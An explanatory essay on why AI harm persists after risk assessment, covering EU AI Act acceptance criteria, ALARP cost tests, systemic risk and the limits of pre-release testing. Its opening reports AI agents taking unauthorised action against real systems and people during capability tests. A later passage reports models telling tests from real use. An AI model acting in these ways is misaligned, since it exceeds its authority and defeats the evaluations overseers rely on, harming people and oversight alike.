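# Residual and systemic harms that remain after AI risk assessment and mitigation

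## What residual and systemic harm mean, and how risk management works

AI risk management means looking for ways an AI system could hurt people, testing for them, adding safeguards and accepting the risk that remains. Most developers and regulators rely on it, but some harm gets past it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) taking unauthorised action against real computer systems and people. This happened during capability tests, which were part of the safety work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs.

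Residual harm is harm that occurs even though someone assessed the system and applied safeguards. Systemic harm arises from interactions among many systems, people and institutions, and can occur even when no single system has failed. The two overlap a good deal, because an assessor who examines one product will rarely see what it does in combination with others.

### The process, followed through one hiring tool

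Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications, and a chain of shops uses it to rank 10,000 applications a year. EU law calls the software company the provider, because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and the chain the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. The figures in this example are invented.

The provider starts by listing hazards, meaning possible sources of harm. The program might mark down people with gaps in their work history, many of whom were ill or raising children. It might misread foreign diplomas. A recruiter might use it for a kind of job its makers hadn't considered.

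Next comes an estimate of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Risk is the combination of the two. The EU's AI Act, the bloc's general law on the technology, uses the same pair: the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, gives risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, splits the probability in two, on the ground that a failure and a harm are different events. The failure is the program scoring a good applicant too low. The harm is that applicant losing the job. For each application the expected loss is then

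$$E[L] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F) \times E[S \mid H, F]$$

where *F* is the failure, *H* the harm that follows from it and *S* the severity. If the program underrates a good applicant in 4% of applications, if nobody checks its work, and if each wrongly rejected person spends three extra months without a job, the sum is 0.04 × 1 × 3, or 0.12 months per application. Over a year that makes 400 people and 1,200 months. This is the inherent risk, the risk before anyone counts a safeguard.

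The number of months someone spends out of work is a crude measure of severity. *HALF* (2025), a method for testing language models for fairness, grades harms by how hard they are to reverse, how vulnerable the affected people are and how quickly bias turns into harm. It lists job seekers facing discrimination among the people who often lack the means to contest a decision. The AI Act classes recruitment tools as "high-risk" for related reasons, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for that class (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

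The provider now compares its estimate with an acceptance criterion, the test for deciding whether a risk may be taken. Suppose the limit is 150 wrongful rejections per 10,000 applications. (It might come from a statute, from a rule such as "as low as reasonably practicable", or from a meeting.) The estimate of 400 is too high, so the provider applies safeguards. It removes employment dates from the data the program sees, which halves the failures to 2%. It has the chain assign a recruiter to reread the low-ranked applications, which prevents the wrongful rejection of half of the people the program had underrated. It also writes instructions that warn against using the tool for managers. The estimate falls to 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 100 people a year, which is the residual risk. This is under the limit, so the provider accepts it and sells the product. It then monitors complaints and hiring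 figures, and repeats the process if either looks worse than the estimate.

The risk management loop and most of its vocabulary come from product safety, in particular from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is guidance from the two big international standards bodies to writers of safety standards on how to treat risk. The order of the safeguards also comes from Guide 51: change the design, then add protection, then inform the user. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also traces the AI Act to product safety regulation. This origin matters because product safety is built around a single product with a maker who can change it.

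### Residual risk is a forecast, residual harm an event

The most widely used American statement of these ideas is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide now under revision. Its opening chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and residual risk as the risk remaining after "risk treatment", a phrase it takes from an international vocabulary of risk terms. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because nobody can eliminate every failure and organisations that expect otherwise waste resources. The chapter sets no level of tolerable risk, but it advises developers to stop where severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophe threatens.

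NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* uses a definition from COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing associations. It defines inherent risk as the risk "to an entity" when management has taken no action aimed at altering its severity. The entity is an organisation, so for the chain of shops the risk would be lawsuits and bad publicity. The applicants risk months without pay, and an assessment can cover the harm to the chain thoroughly but barely address the harm to them. Srivastava defines inherent risk by the consequences of the system's use, whoever suffers them, and keeps a dangerous use in the high-consequence class however good its safeguards are.

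NIST also writes that residual risk "directly impacts" users and affected communities, which conflates risk with harm. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes residual risk as the potential for harm that remains after precautions, not the harm left when something has gone wrong. The provider's figure of 100 people is a forecast. A year later there will be a true number, though perhaps nobody will count it. It could be 300, which would make the forecast a bad one, but even if it is exactly 100, those 100 people will have lost jobs they should have had. The provider's decision to accept the risk does nothing for them, so Srivastava's rules forbid recording the acceptance of a risk, or its transfer to somebody else, as a reduction in harm.

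Assessors can never forecast a residual risk of zero. Suppose the provider feeds the program 299 test applications and it makes no mistakes. By Srivastava's calculation, that result supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a mistake. The trials must also be independent of one another and resemble the applications that real people send. Srivastava therefore asks assessors to report residual risk as an upper bound or to state that they cannot estimate it.

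Events can at least be counted, in principle. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Schwab and colleagues treat this rise as an indicator, not a complete picture. The count is a weak measure of residual harm in particular, because it depends on what people notice and report and doesn't separate systems that had been assessed from those that hadn't.

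### What "systemic" means

The term "systemic risk" came to AI law from banking. During the bank runs of the 1930s, failures at local banks spread to others, and economists needed a name for the danger to banking as a whole. Hacker and colleagues trace the term's entry into policy through the Lamfalussy Report of 1990 and, after the crash of 2008, an EU regulation that defines systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. A much-cited definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with "breakdowns in individual parts or components". The failure of one bank is therefore not necessarily a systemic event, though even a small bank can start one.

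Two EU laws now use the term for digital technology, and they do not mean the same thing by it. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has no definition. It has a list. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess four kinds of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- damage to fundamental rights;
- damage to civic discourse, elections and public security;
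- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and serious physical or mental injury.

The AI Act defines systemic risk for general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks and underlie chatbots. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced such models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale to products built on the model. The law presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply, narrows the scope further in practice by specifying four risks, which do not include discrimination: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

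So if half the employers in a country bought the hiring tool, it would be "high-risk" under the AI Act but would carry no "systemic risk" in that Act's sense, unless the danger came from a frontier model and was markedly greater than in older models. Under the Digital Services Act, the answer would depend on whether the tool was part of a sufficiently large platform.

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act defines systemic risk wrongly. Research on financial crises focused on interactions, whereas the Act bases the risk on the properties of a single model. A model can even drop out of the category because a rival releases a better one, although its own users and errors have not changed. The researchers acknowledge that a threshold spares small firms, makes clear who is covered and directs regulators to the most likely sources of harm. Those are good reasons for imposing duties on only a few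 companies, but poor reasons for defining systemic risk as something only those companies' models can cause.

The broad sense of systemic risk omits the threshold. Hacker and colleagues identify a systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether it exceeds the sum of individual harms, how irreversible it is, and the complexity that lets it cascade unpredictably. They find such risks at four levels: one model that very many organisations use, several models that fail together, models built into large platforms, and models built into institutions such as the police. Usage varies even within this broad sense. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks, though these have little to do with cascades.

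SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from different agencies to flag likely welfare fraud, illustrates the broad sense. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a feedback loop around it. In this loop, investigators focus on groups the system has wrongly labelled high-risk, and people in those groups react by moving house or applying for fewer benefits. The state then misreads the changed behaviour as information about social need, and later versions of the system keep the same groups under scrutiny, so correcting one faulty score would not break the loop.

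### Four routes by which harm survives

Harm remains after risk management because someone accepts it, the assessment misses it, the safeguards only partly prevent it, or it lies outside the unit the assessor examined.

The hundred rejections in the forecast are accepted harm. Nobody made a mistake in the procedure, and a better test would not help the rejected applicants. The limit of 150 is open to dispute, and so is who had the authority to set it. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a low risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on people who had no say and no means of redress.

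Missed harm is harm that the provider did not forecast. The provider may have tested on last year's applicants, who differed from this year's. It may also have counted only failures and overlooked harm from a system that meets every requirement, which Srivastava treats as a separate pathway. For example, a program could predict quite accurately who will stay longest in a job and so shut out people who care for sick relatives. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for advanced models to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An assessment can also be correct at first and become outdated. Van Lier and colleagues mention playgrounds where children have burned themselves on the equipment as summers have grown hotter.

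The recruiter who rereads the low-ranked applications catches half of the people the program underrated, though that rate may have been measured when the recruiter was attentive and had little else to do. Srivastava distinguishes safeguards that merely exist from those whose design has been reviewed, those whose effect has been measured under realistic conditions, and those that an independent party has verified. A provider that treats a safeguard as verified when it merely exists will underestimate the remaining harm. Even if a safeguard is verified to stop half the harm, the other half remains.

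A risk assessment usually covers one product from one provider at one moment. Often it covers only part of a product. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, found that most target isolated components, chiefly the model or its outputs, and overlook harms that emerge when components interact. The law can also narrow the scope. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the AI Act's rule on risk management, limits the duty to manage risks to those that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. If ten chains use different programs with the same flaw and all reject the same applicant, each chain's records may show only one tolerable error.

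The period a risk assessment covers is its least visible boundary. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "trajectory neglect" to mean underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. It argues that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a system's answers does not show that the system is safe for sustained use. It adds that a change in the user does not prove harm, since advice is often meant to change people. Harm can also continue after a system is withdrawn. *AI Debris* (2026) applies this point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring program. It counts the families' financial losses and loss of custody of their children among the harms that withdrawing a system does not undo.

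## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and by what test

The provider in the hiring example stopped at 100 wrongful rejections a year because its limit was 150. EU law would let it choose that limit itself. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges. But the provider must run the risk management system, and for hiring tools and most other high-risk uses it also certifies its own compliance without an outside body. National authorities can later ask for the file and disagree with the provider's judgment.

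The Act doesn't define "acceptable" either, but it does require a judgement on the total risk as well as on each hazard. Suppose misread foreign diplomas keep another 70 people a year from getting a job, on top of the 100. Each hazard is under the limit of 150, but the total is 170, so the provider would have to do more. Different kinds of harm can't be added up this way. Correcting a bias can mean collecting more data about applicants' sex or health, which makes a leak more damaging, and the Act doesn't say how to weigh discrimination against privacy.

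The European Commission's text of Article 9 is more specific about the order of safeguards. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. For risks it can't eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. In the hiring example, deleting employment dates is a design measure, the recruiter who rereads low-ranked applications is a control, and the warning about managers is information. This order is meant to stop a provider from leaving a fixable fault in the program and just mentioning it in the manual. The provider must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", which it chooses itself but must fix before it sees the results.

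These duties are not yet binding. The Digital Omnibus amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

British defence procurement gives the decision to more people. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance*, a procedure for military projects, the contractor, the project safety manager and a safety panel must agree that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. They should decide early how they will reach agreement, and in many cases they should also take account of regulators and users. The AI Act does not require this kind of agreement before a hiring tool goes on sale.

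### Four tests, one hiring program

Lawyers and engineers have proposed four main tests for when to stop reducing a risk. Under a cost-benefit test, the provider adopts a safeguard if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a stricter test from British safety law, under which the provider may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English judges set out this reading in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the death of a miner. A third test, reduction as far as technically feasible, ignores cost if read literally. The fourth, precaution, applies mainly when risk estimates are poor, and it favours erring on the side of safety.

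The first three can be written as one inequality. Let *C* be the yearly cost of a safeguard and Δ*R* the harm it prevents in a year, expressed in money. The provider must adopt the safeguard if

$$C \le k \times \Delta R$$

With *k* = 1 this is a cost-benefit test. ALARP sets *k* somewhere above 1, and "as far as technically feasible" makes it infinite.

The hiring program still wrongly rejects 100 people a year. Each loses three months' work, and if a month is worth €2,500 in wages, each loses €7,500 and together they lose €750,000 a year. The provider could retrain the program on corrected records. It could also build a second program, trained separately, and have recruiters read every application on which the two disagree. Finally, it could build a separate program for each of the chain's forty kinds of job. The figures are again invented. Each row assumes that the provider has already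 taken the steps above it, and the ALARP column uses *k* = 3.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | People spared | Harm prevented | Cost-benefit | ALARP | Technically feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on corrected records | €60,000 | 30 | €225,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| Add a second program | €300,000 | 20 | €150,000 | Not required | Required | Required |
| Build forty programs | €1,500,000 | 10 | €75,000 | Not required | Not required | Required |
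| People still wrongly rejected | | | | 70 | 50 | 40 |

The second program costs twice what it saves, which isn't grossly disproportionate if the threshold is three times. The forty programs cost twenty times what they save, which exceeds that threshold. So what happens to thirty people a year depends on which test is used, even though everyone agrees on the facts.

ALARP is stricter than the fixed limit in that it can require the provider to keep reducing the risk after getting below 150, which is where the provider stopped. In British practice, ALARP usually operates between two lines. Above the upper line, the risk is never allowed. Below the lower line, no further reduction is required. Between them, the duty to keep reducing the risk continues. A limit of 150 would be the upper line, so the provider would still have to consider the second program after getting under it.

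The answer in this example depends heavily on *k* and on the price of harm. No law fixes *k* at three. The legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that some risk managers let *k* rise steeply with the size of the risk, which suits harms that are unlikely but enormous. The price of harm raises a more uncomfortable problem, because people can get less protection from the same error if they are poorer, even when the number affected is the same. If the applicants are part-time shelf-stackers who earn €1,250 a month, the second program prevents only €75,000 of harm. Three times that is €225,000, so the provider no longer has to pay €300,000 for the program. An assessor can avoid this disparity by using one value for everybody, but somebody has to decide to do so.

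Precaution changes the inputs to these tests. If the provider has tested the program on so few applications that the true failure rate could be three times its estimate, a cautious assessor would use the higher rate, which triples the estimated harm that each safeguard prevents. The second program then prevents €450,000 of harm for €300,000 and passes even the cost-benefit test. The forty programs still fail ALARP. Stronger precaution would keep the program off the market until the provider had better figures. That would protect applicants from the program but leave them with whatever the chain did before, and tired recruiters reading 10,000 applications also make mistakes.

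These calculations don't settle whether the program should exist. ALARP can show that no further safeguard is worth its cost even when the remaining risk is far too high for the benefit the product provides. European medical device law therefore also compares the whole device's benefits with its risks. It is disputed whether Article 9 of the AI Act permits that comparison for AI. Supporters note that the Act classes both a medical device and a program for awarding bonuses as "high-risk", although society could reasonably accept more risk from the medical device. Opponents answer that the Act is designed to prevent risks and leaves almost no room for considering a system's usefulness.

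### Why "as far as possible" didn't survive

The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) makes the fullest case against that wording. It argues that the requirement was unworkable, since a developer can always add one more safeguard, and that it would make companies less honest.

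Their evidence comes from medical devices. The proposal borrowed the phrase "as far as possible" from the EU's medical device rules but left out the accompanying definition, under which a manufacturer needn't reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission had also read the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP, and the standard's European version later required reduction "without there being room for economic considerations". The trade group for the bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep the cost-benefit analysis but put it in a separate document.

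Manufacturers still weighed cost but stopped showing it, and certifiers came to accept "state of the art" safeguards as proof that a risk was as low as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find that phrase nearly circular, since it isn't clear whether standards must follow the state of the art or define it. They add that smaller AI firms would probably follow the big technology companies, which have their own reasons for the risks they accept. In January 2023, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept from AI, to keep up with OpenAI.

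If a rule forbids a calculation that people can't avoid, they will probably do it in private. This is a plausible way for strict wording to backfire, but the evidence here is a few stories from the medical device industry. They don't prove that strict wording always backfires, and nobody measured whether devices became more or less safe.

The two scholars would have made reasonableness an explicit part of the test. In negligence law, a court decides whether someone took reasonable care by considering the likelihood and severity of the harm, the cost of precautions and how much they would have interfered with the activity. The scholars point out that a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many deaths, but hardly anybody wants one. They suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise between the EU institutions because it considers cost but gives it less weight than reducing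 risk.

They concede that reasonable people weigh these factors differently, that even judges find the weighing hard, and that a company has an interest in settling every doubt in favour of lower costs. They also concede that "as far as possible" at least signals that the regulator won't tolerate recklessness. They answer that regulators and the people affected should help to set the criterion, and that standards committees shouldn't set it alone because their members come mostly from industry and know little about human rights.

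The final Act adopted about half of this advice. "As far as possible" became "in as far as technically feasible", and providers need only look for risks that are "reasonably foreseeable" and adopt measures that are "appropriate and targeted". The European Parliament had also wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant, but Article 9(5) omits both the word "reasonably" and the outside involvement. The draft required providers to communicate residual risks to users, meaning the companies that deploy a system. The final article dropped that requirement, though deployers must still get instructions that cover foreseeable risks. Neither version provided for telling applicants about the residual risk.

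Lawyers disagree about which test the Act contains. On an economic reading, the removal of "as far as possible" allows a cost-benefit test, because anything stricter would make providers spend more on safety than society gains from it and would fit poorly with the Act's aim of supporting innovation. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* instead connects the Act's notion of acceptable residual risk with ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The phrase "technically feasible" seems stricter than either test, but it applies to design measures, not to the final judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Technical standards are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because the Commission asked the standards bodies for general requirements that cover many uses, and such requirements can't specify how many wrongful rejections are too many. In practice each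 provider will choose a reading, and courts may eventually reject some of them.

### Limited, justified and open to revision

All four tests depend on how much risk remains, and van Lier and colleagues propose a criterion that also depends on who bears it. They write about autonomous robots that keep learning after release and whose makers can't predict everything they will do. Some harm from these robots is inevitable, but the researchers deny that this makes it acceptable. They accept a residual risk only if it is limited, somebody can justify it publicly, and the judgement stays open to change.

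"Limited" means that there are credible bounds on the harm. To establish them, an assessor has to consider not only probability and severity but also how many people the risk affects, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether several minor risks could add up to a serious one. A fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair, while a catastrophe may be intolerable however improbable it is. The sums above don't capture that difference because they treat a one-in-a-million chance of a million losses as equal to one certain loss.

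Whether accepting a risk is justified depends on who carries it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. Van Lier and colleagues draw on an older distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. People may put up with a technology because they don't know what it does or have no alternative, and the job applicants are in that position. The chain's willingness to buy the program and the applicants' willingness to apply show only that the chain wants to save money and the applicants want work. The provider could offer a better justification if it published its expected error rate and gave every low-ranked applicant a quick human review on request. This might spare no more people than another safeguard at the same price, but it would make the decision less one-sided.

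To keep the judgement open to revision, the researchers would treat the arrival of such machines as a social experiment, releasing them step by step and stopping if the risk turns out to be worse than expected. That seems sensible for robots, but it fits less well with software that a company can sell to every large employer in a year. People in a medical experiment also normally consent to take part, while people affected by this software may not have. The criterion requires risks to be reduced "as far as reasonably possible", which brings back the argument about *k*, and it doesn't settle who decides whether a public justification is good enough. It is more useful as a list of questions that a provider should have to answer than as a replacement for ALARP.

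### Can a provider accept a risk to somebody's rights?

The AI Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and many lawyers think the language of acceptable risk fails when applied to fundamental rights. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives decisions about public benefits and asylum as cases where AI can profoundly affect rights.

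Part of the objection concerns measurement. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, an article on the draft Act, Grozdanovski and De Cooman point out that EU environmental and health law deals with physical threats that scientists can measure, whereas violations of rights are difficult to quantify. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but a provider can still gather evidence, for example by counting how often its program rejects qualified women and qualified men. However, there are many ways to define a fair result, and a program can pass on one definition and fail on another, so a provider that chooses its own metric may choose a flattering one.

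The deeper objection, that cost should not limit some protections, would remain even if every measurement were perfect. In the table above, ALARP leaves ten more people wrongly rejected than the strictest test does, because sparing them would cost someone else €1.5 million. If the program rejects those people because they took time off to have children, they have a claim to equal treatment. Cost may be a reasonable limit on fixing faulty products, but it doesn't normally weaken a claim like that. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". It also notes that only a narrow class of deployers, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, has to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. A chain of shops buying a hiring tool would not have to.

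Defenders of the Act reply that courts balance rights all the time. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on most rights if those limits are provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Only a few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute. EU equality law even lets an employer use a neutral-looking rule that puts women at a disadvantage if the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes the underlying objective of the Act's whole approach as a proportionate balance between innovation and fundamental values. On this view, rights law has always allowed some interference, and risk management helps companies find it early and reduce it.

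This reply shows that a right may sometimes be weighed against other things, but it gives much less support to a provider who does the weighing alone. In the design of regulation, "proportionate" means that the burden on companies should match the risk, but in rights law it means that whoever interferes with a right must show that no gentler method would have worked. The second hiring program is a gentler method, and a judge might or might not accept its €300,000 cost as a reason not to use it. A court also hears from the person who lost out, while a provider working through Article 9 decides before anyone has applied.

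Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a medley of product safety and rights protection, and warn that it may deliver too little of both. A book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, similarly concludes that the Act may do far less for fundamental rights than it promises. Both warnings predate any enforcement of the high-risk rules, so they are based on the Act's text rather than its effects. The Act leaves discrimination law in place, which limits the damage. An applicant could win a case against the chain even though the provider's file recorded the risk as acceptable, but only if she found out what the program had done. The Act also bans a short list of practices outright, without any balancing.

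### Developers of the largest models write their limits down first

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also choose their own acceptance criteria. Those that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must set these criteria in advance and show them to a regulator, under Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

For each of the Code's four named risks, such as cyberattack, a signatory defines measurable risk tiers by what a model can do. At least one tier must exceed the current model's capabilities, so that the developer decides how to respond before a model reaches it. METR's *Safety & Security Framework*, a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a tier for models that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks of a given sophistication. A model in that tier would pose an unacceptable risk unless adequate safeguards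 were in place. The template is only a suggestion, and the Code doesn't prescribe where any tier begins.

The developer then compares its model with the tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and people getting round the safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the developer may proceed. If it isn't, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, strengthen the safeguards and assess the risk again.

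CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company that sets its thresholds beforehand can't quietly relax them when a release date is approaching. When the Code came out in July 2025, reviews of leading developers had found that hardly any defined an acceptable level of risk. Developers may still revise their frameworks, but they have to record what they changed and why, and give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. Fixing tiers in advance therefore constrains a company only to the extent that the AI Office reviews the changes and objects to them.

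By the time a model goes on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report that justifies its acceptance of the risk, describes the conditions under which the justification would fail, and explains whether outsiders influenced the decision. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the developer must explain why. But the model can go on the market without the AI Office's approval, and a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends a shorter one.

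Until August 2026 the AI Office had little power to act against a bad justification. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the change on 2 August as a move from informal engagement to compulsion, and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta declined to sign. The Commission can now investigate and fine developers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns clients that failing to answer a request for information or model access may itself lead to a fine. The Commission still calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and stresses continuity with its earlier approach. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, an official similarly spoke of "constructive dialogue".

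Dialogue might work well, since regulators often learn more from a company that isn't expecting a lawsuit. But it requires staff who can argue with a developer's engineers on equal terms, and the experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Outsiders can't do much to make up for a shortage of such staff, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET regards this as a serious weakness because the public can't judge whether the tiers are any good.

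### What the platforms' ratings look like

Large online platforms have been assessing their own residual risks for longer. The Digital Services Act requires them to assess systemic risks, a term it uses in its own sense, and to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" safeguards. An independent auditor then checks their compliance, and the platforms publish a version of the results. Three years of these reports now exist, and they are the best available evidence of what happens when companies write their own acceptance criteria.

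Meta's approach is the most informative of the three considered here. Meta scored its risks before and after applying its controls, so a reader can see how much the company thinks those controls reduce them. X sorted its risks into tiers without disclosing the thresholds between them. TikTok gave a rating of "Medium" without explaining it. A reader can't tell whether TikTok's "Medium" is better or worse than a rating from X, how many people it implies will be harmed, or what would have made the rating "High". Meta's scores also have this problem to some extent. A lower score after controls shows that the company thinks the risk fell, but because the scores have no unit, they can't be compared with what later happened to users.

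Moderation appeals are a rare case where we can look at outcomes instead. Users can complain about a moderation decision, and the Digital Services Act makes large platforms report how often these complaints lead them to reverse a decision. Suppose a video platform receives 500,000 complaints in a year and reverses 250,000 of the decisions (the figures are invented).

Appealed cases are not a random sample, so the reversals don't show that the platform gets half its decisions wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they think they will win. If the platform made 10 million moderation decisions that year, and each reversal corrected a genuine mistake, the error rate would be at least 2.5%. The true rate could be much higher, because many users with a good case never appeal, perhaps because they don't know they can or have given up on the platform. The reversals also reveal little about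 harmful posts that stay up because nobody reports them.

Still, the platform itself reversed each of these decisions after its normal controls had operated, so the count is harder to dispute than a "Medium" rating. Whether 250,000 reversals are acceptable depends on how many decisions the platform made, how long people waited for a correction and what they lost in the meantime. A platform could report those three figures next to its residual-risk rating, and its auditor could then check whether the rating reflected them.

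## Why testing before release misses harm

To compare a risk with its limit, a provider needs an estimate of the risk, and before release that estimate comes mostly from tests. Tests catch common faults easily. If a hiring program underrates one good applicant in 25, a few hundred trial applications will reveal it. Thousands of tests will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 20,000 uses, but that fault will occur fifty times a day in a product with a million daily uses.

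### What a clean run of tests still allows

Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and sees no failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate, the chance that the system fails on any one use. The system passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, so if the tests are independent it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

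$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it gives the earlier figure of 299 clean tests for a rate below 1 in 100.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, the upper bound at 95% confidence. At a million uses a day, that would be 300 failures a day. The true rate may be lower, and the system may never fail. A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. Lower rates are also easy to miss. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 tests will find no failures, and the product will then fail about 100 times a day. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than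 once a day, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

Running three million tests may be practical when each takes a second, but not when each requires an agent to work on a task for ten hours. At that length, even lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 tests and 30,000 hours of running time, which is over three years unless the developer runs many copies at once.

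The two conditions, independent tests and realistic cases, are hard to meet. If a developer makes 10,000 tests by rewording 100 questions 100 times each, and all rewordings of a question pass or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. Or suppose all 10,000 trial applications list domestic diplomas, while 2% of real applicants have foreign ones and the program underrates a tenth of those applicants. The real failure rate is then at least 20 in 10,000, nearly seven times the bound of 3 in 10,000, because that bound holds only for applicants with domestic diplomas.

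Test results also depend on the system staying the same. Srivastava ties each piece of evidence to a configuration, meaning a particular model with its instructions, tools, permissions and data. Under his default rules, a major model update invalidates any result that depends critically on the model. Small patches require only a review, and he acknowledges that his rules don't account for the accumulation of many small patches.

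### Harm from a program that works

So far the harm has come from failures. For that pathway the expected loss is the formula from the hiring example, which begins with *P*(*F*), the chance of a failure. Srivastava keeps it separate from harm caused by intended behaviour and harm caused by misuse. With *A* standing for the system as configured, the expected loss from intended behaviour is the chance that correct behaviour causes harm, times the average severity:

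$$E[L_N \mid A] = P(N \mid A) \times E[S \mid N, A]$$

For misuse, it is the chance that somebody tries, times the chance that the attempt succeeds against the controls, times the average severity of a success:

$$E[L_M \mid A] = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt, controls}) \times E[S \mid \text{success}]$$

The program in the earlier example accurately predicts who will stay longest in a job, and so marks down people who care for sick relatives. If it shuts out 100 capable carers in every 10,000 applications, and each spends three extra months without work, the expected loss from intended behaviour is 0.01 × 3, or 0.03 months per application. At 10,000 applications a year, the total is 300 months a year.

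Suppose the provider tests the program for accuracy and it never fails. *P*(*F*) is zero, so the expected loss from failure is zero. The carers still lose 300 months, because that loss comes from the program's intended behaviour and doesn't depend on *P*(*F*). More clean tests wouldn't change this, and a more accurate program might shut out even more carers. Finding this harm requires looking at whom the program rejects and what happens to them afterwards.

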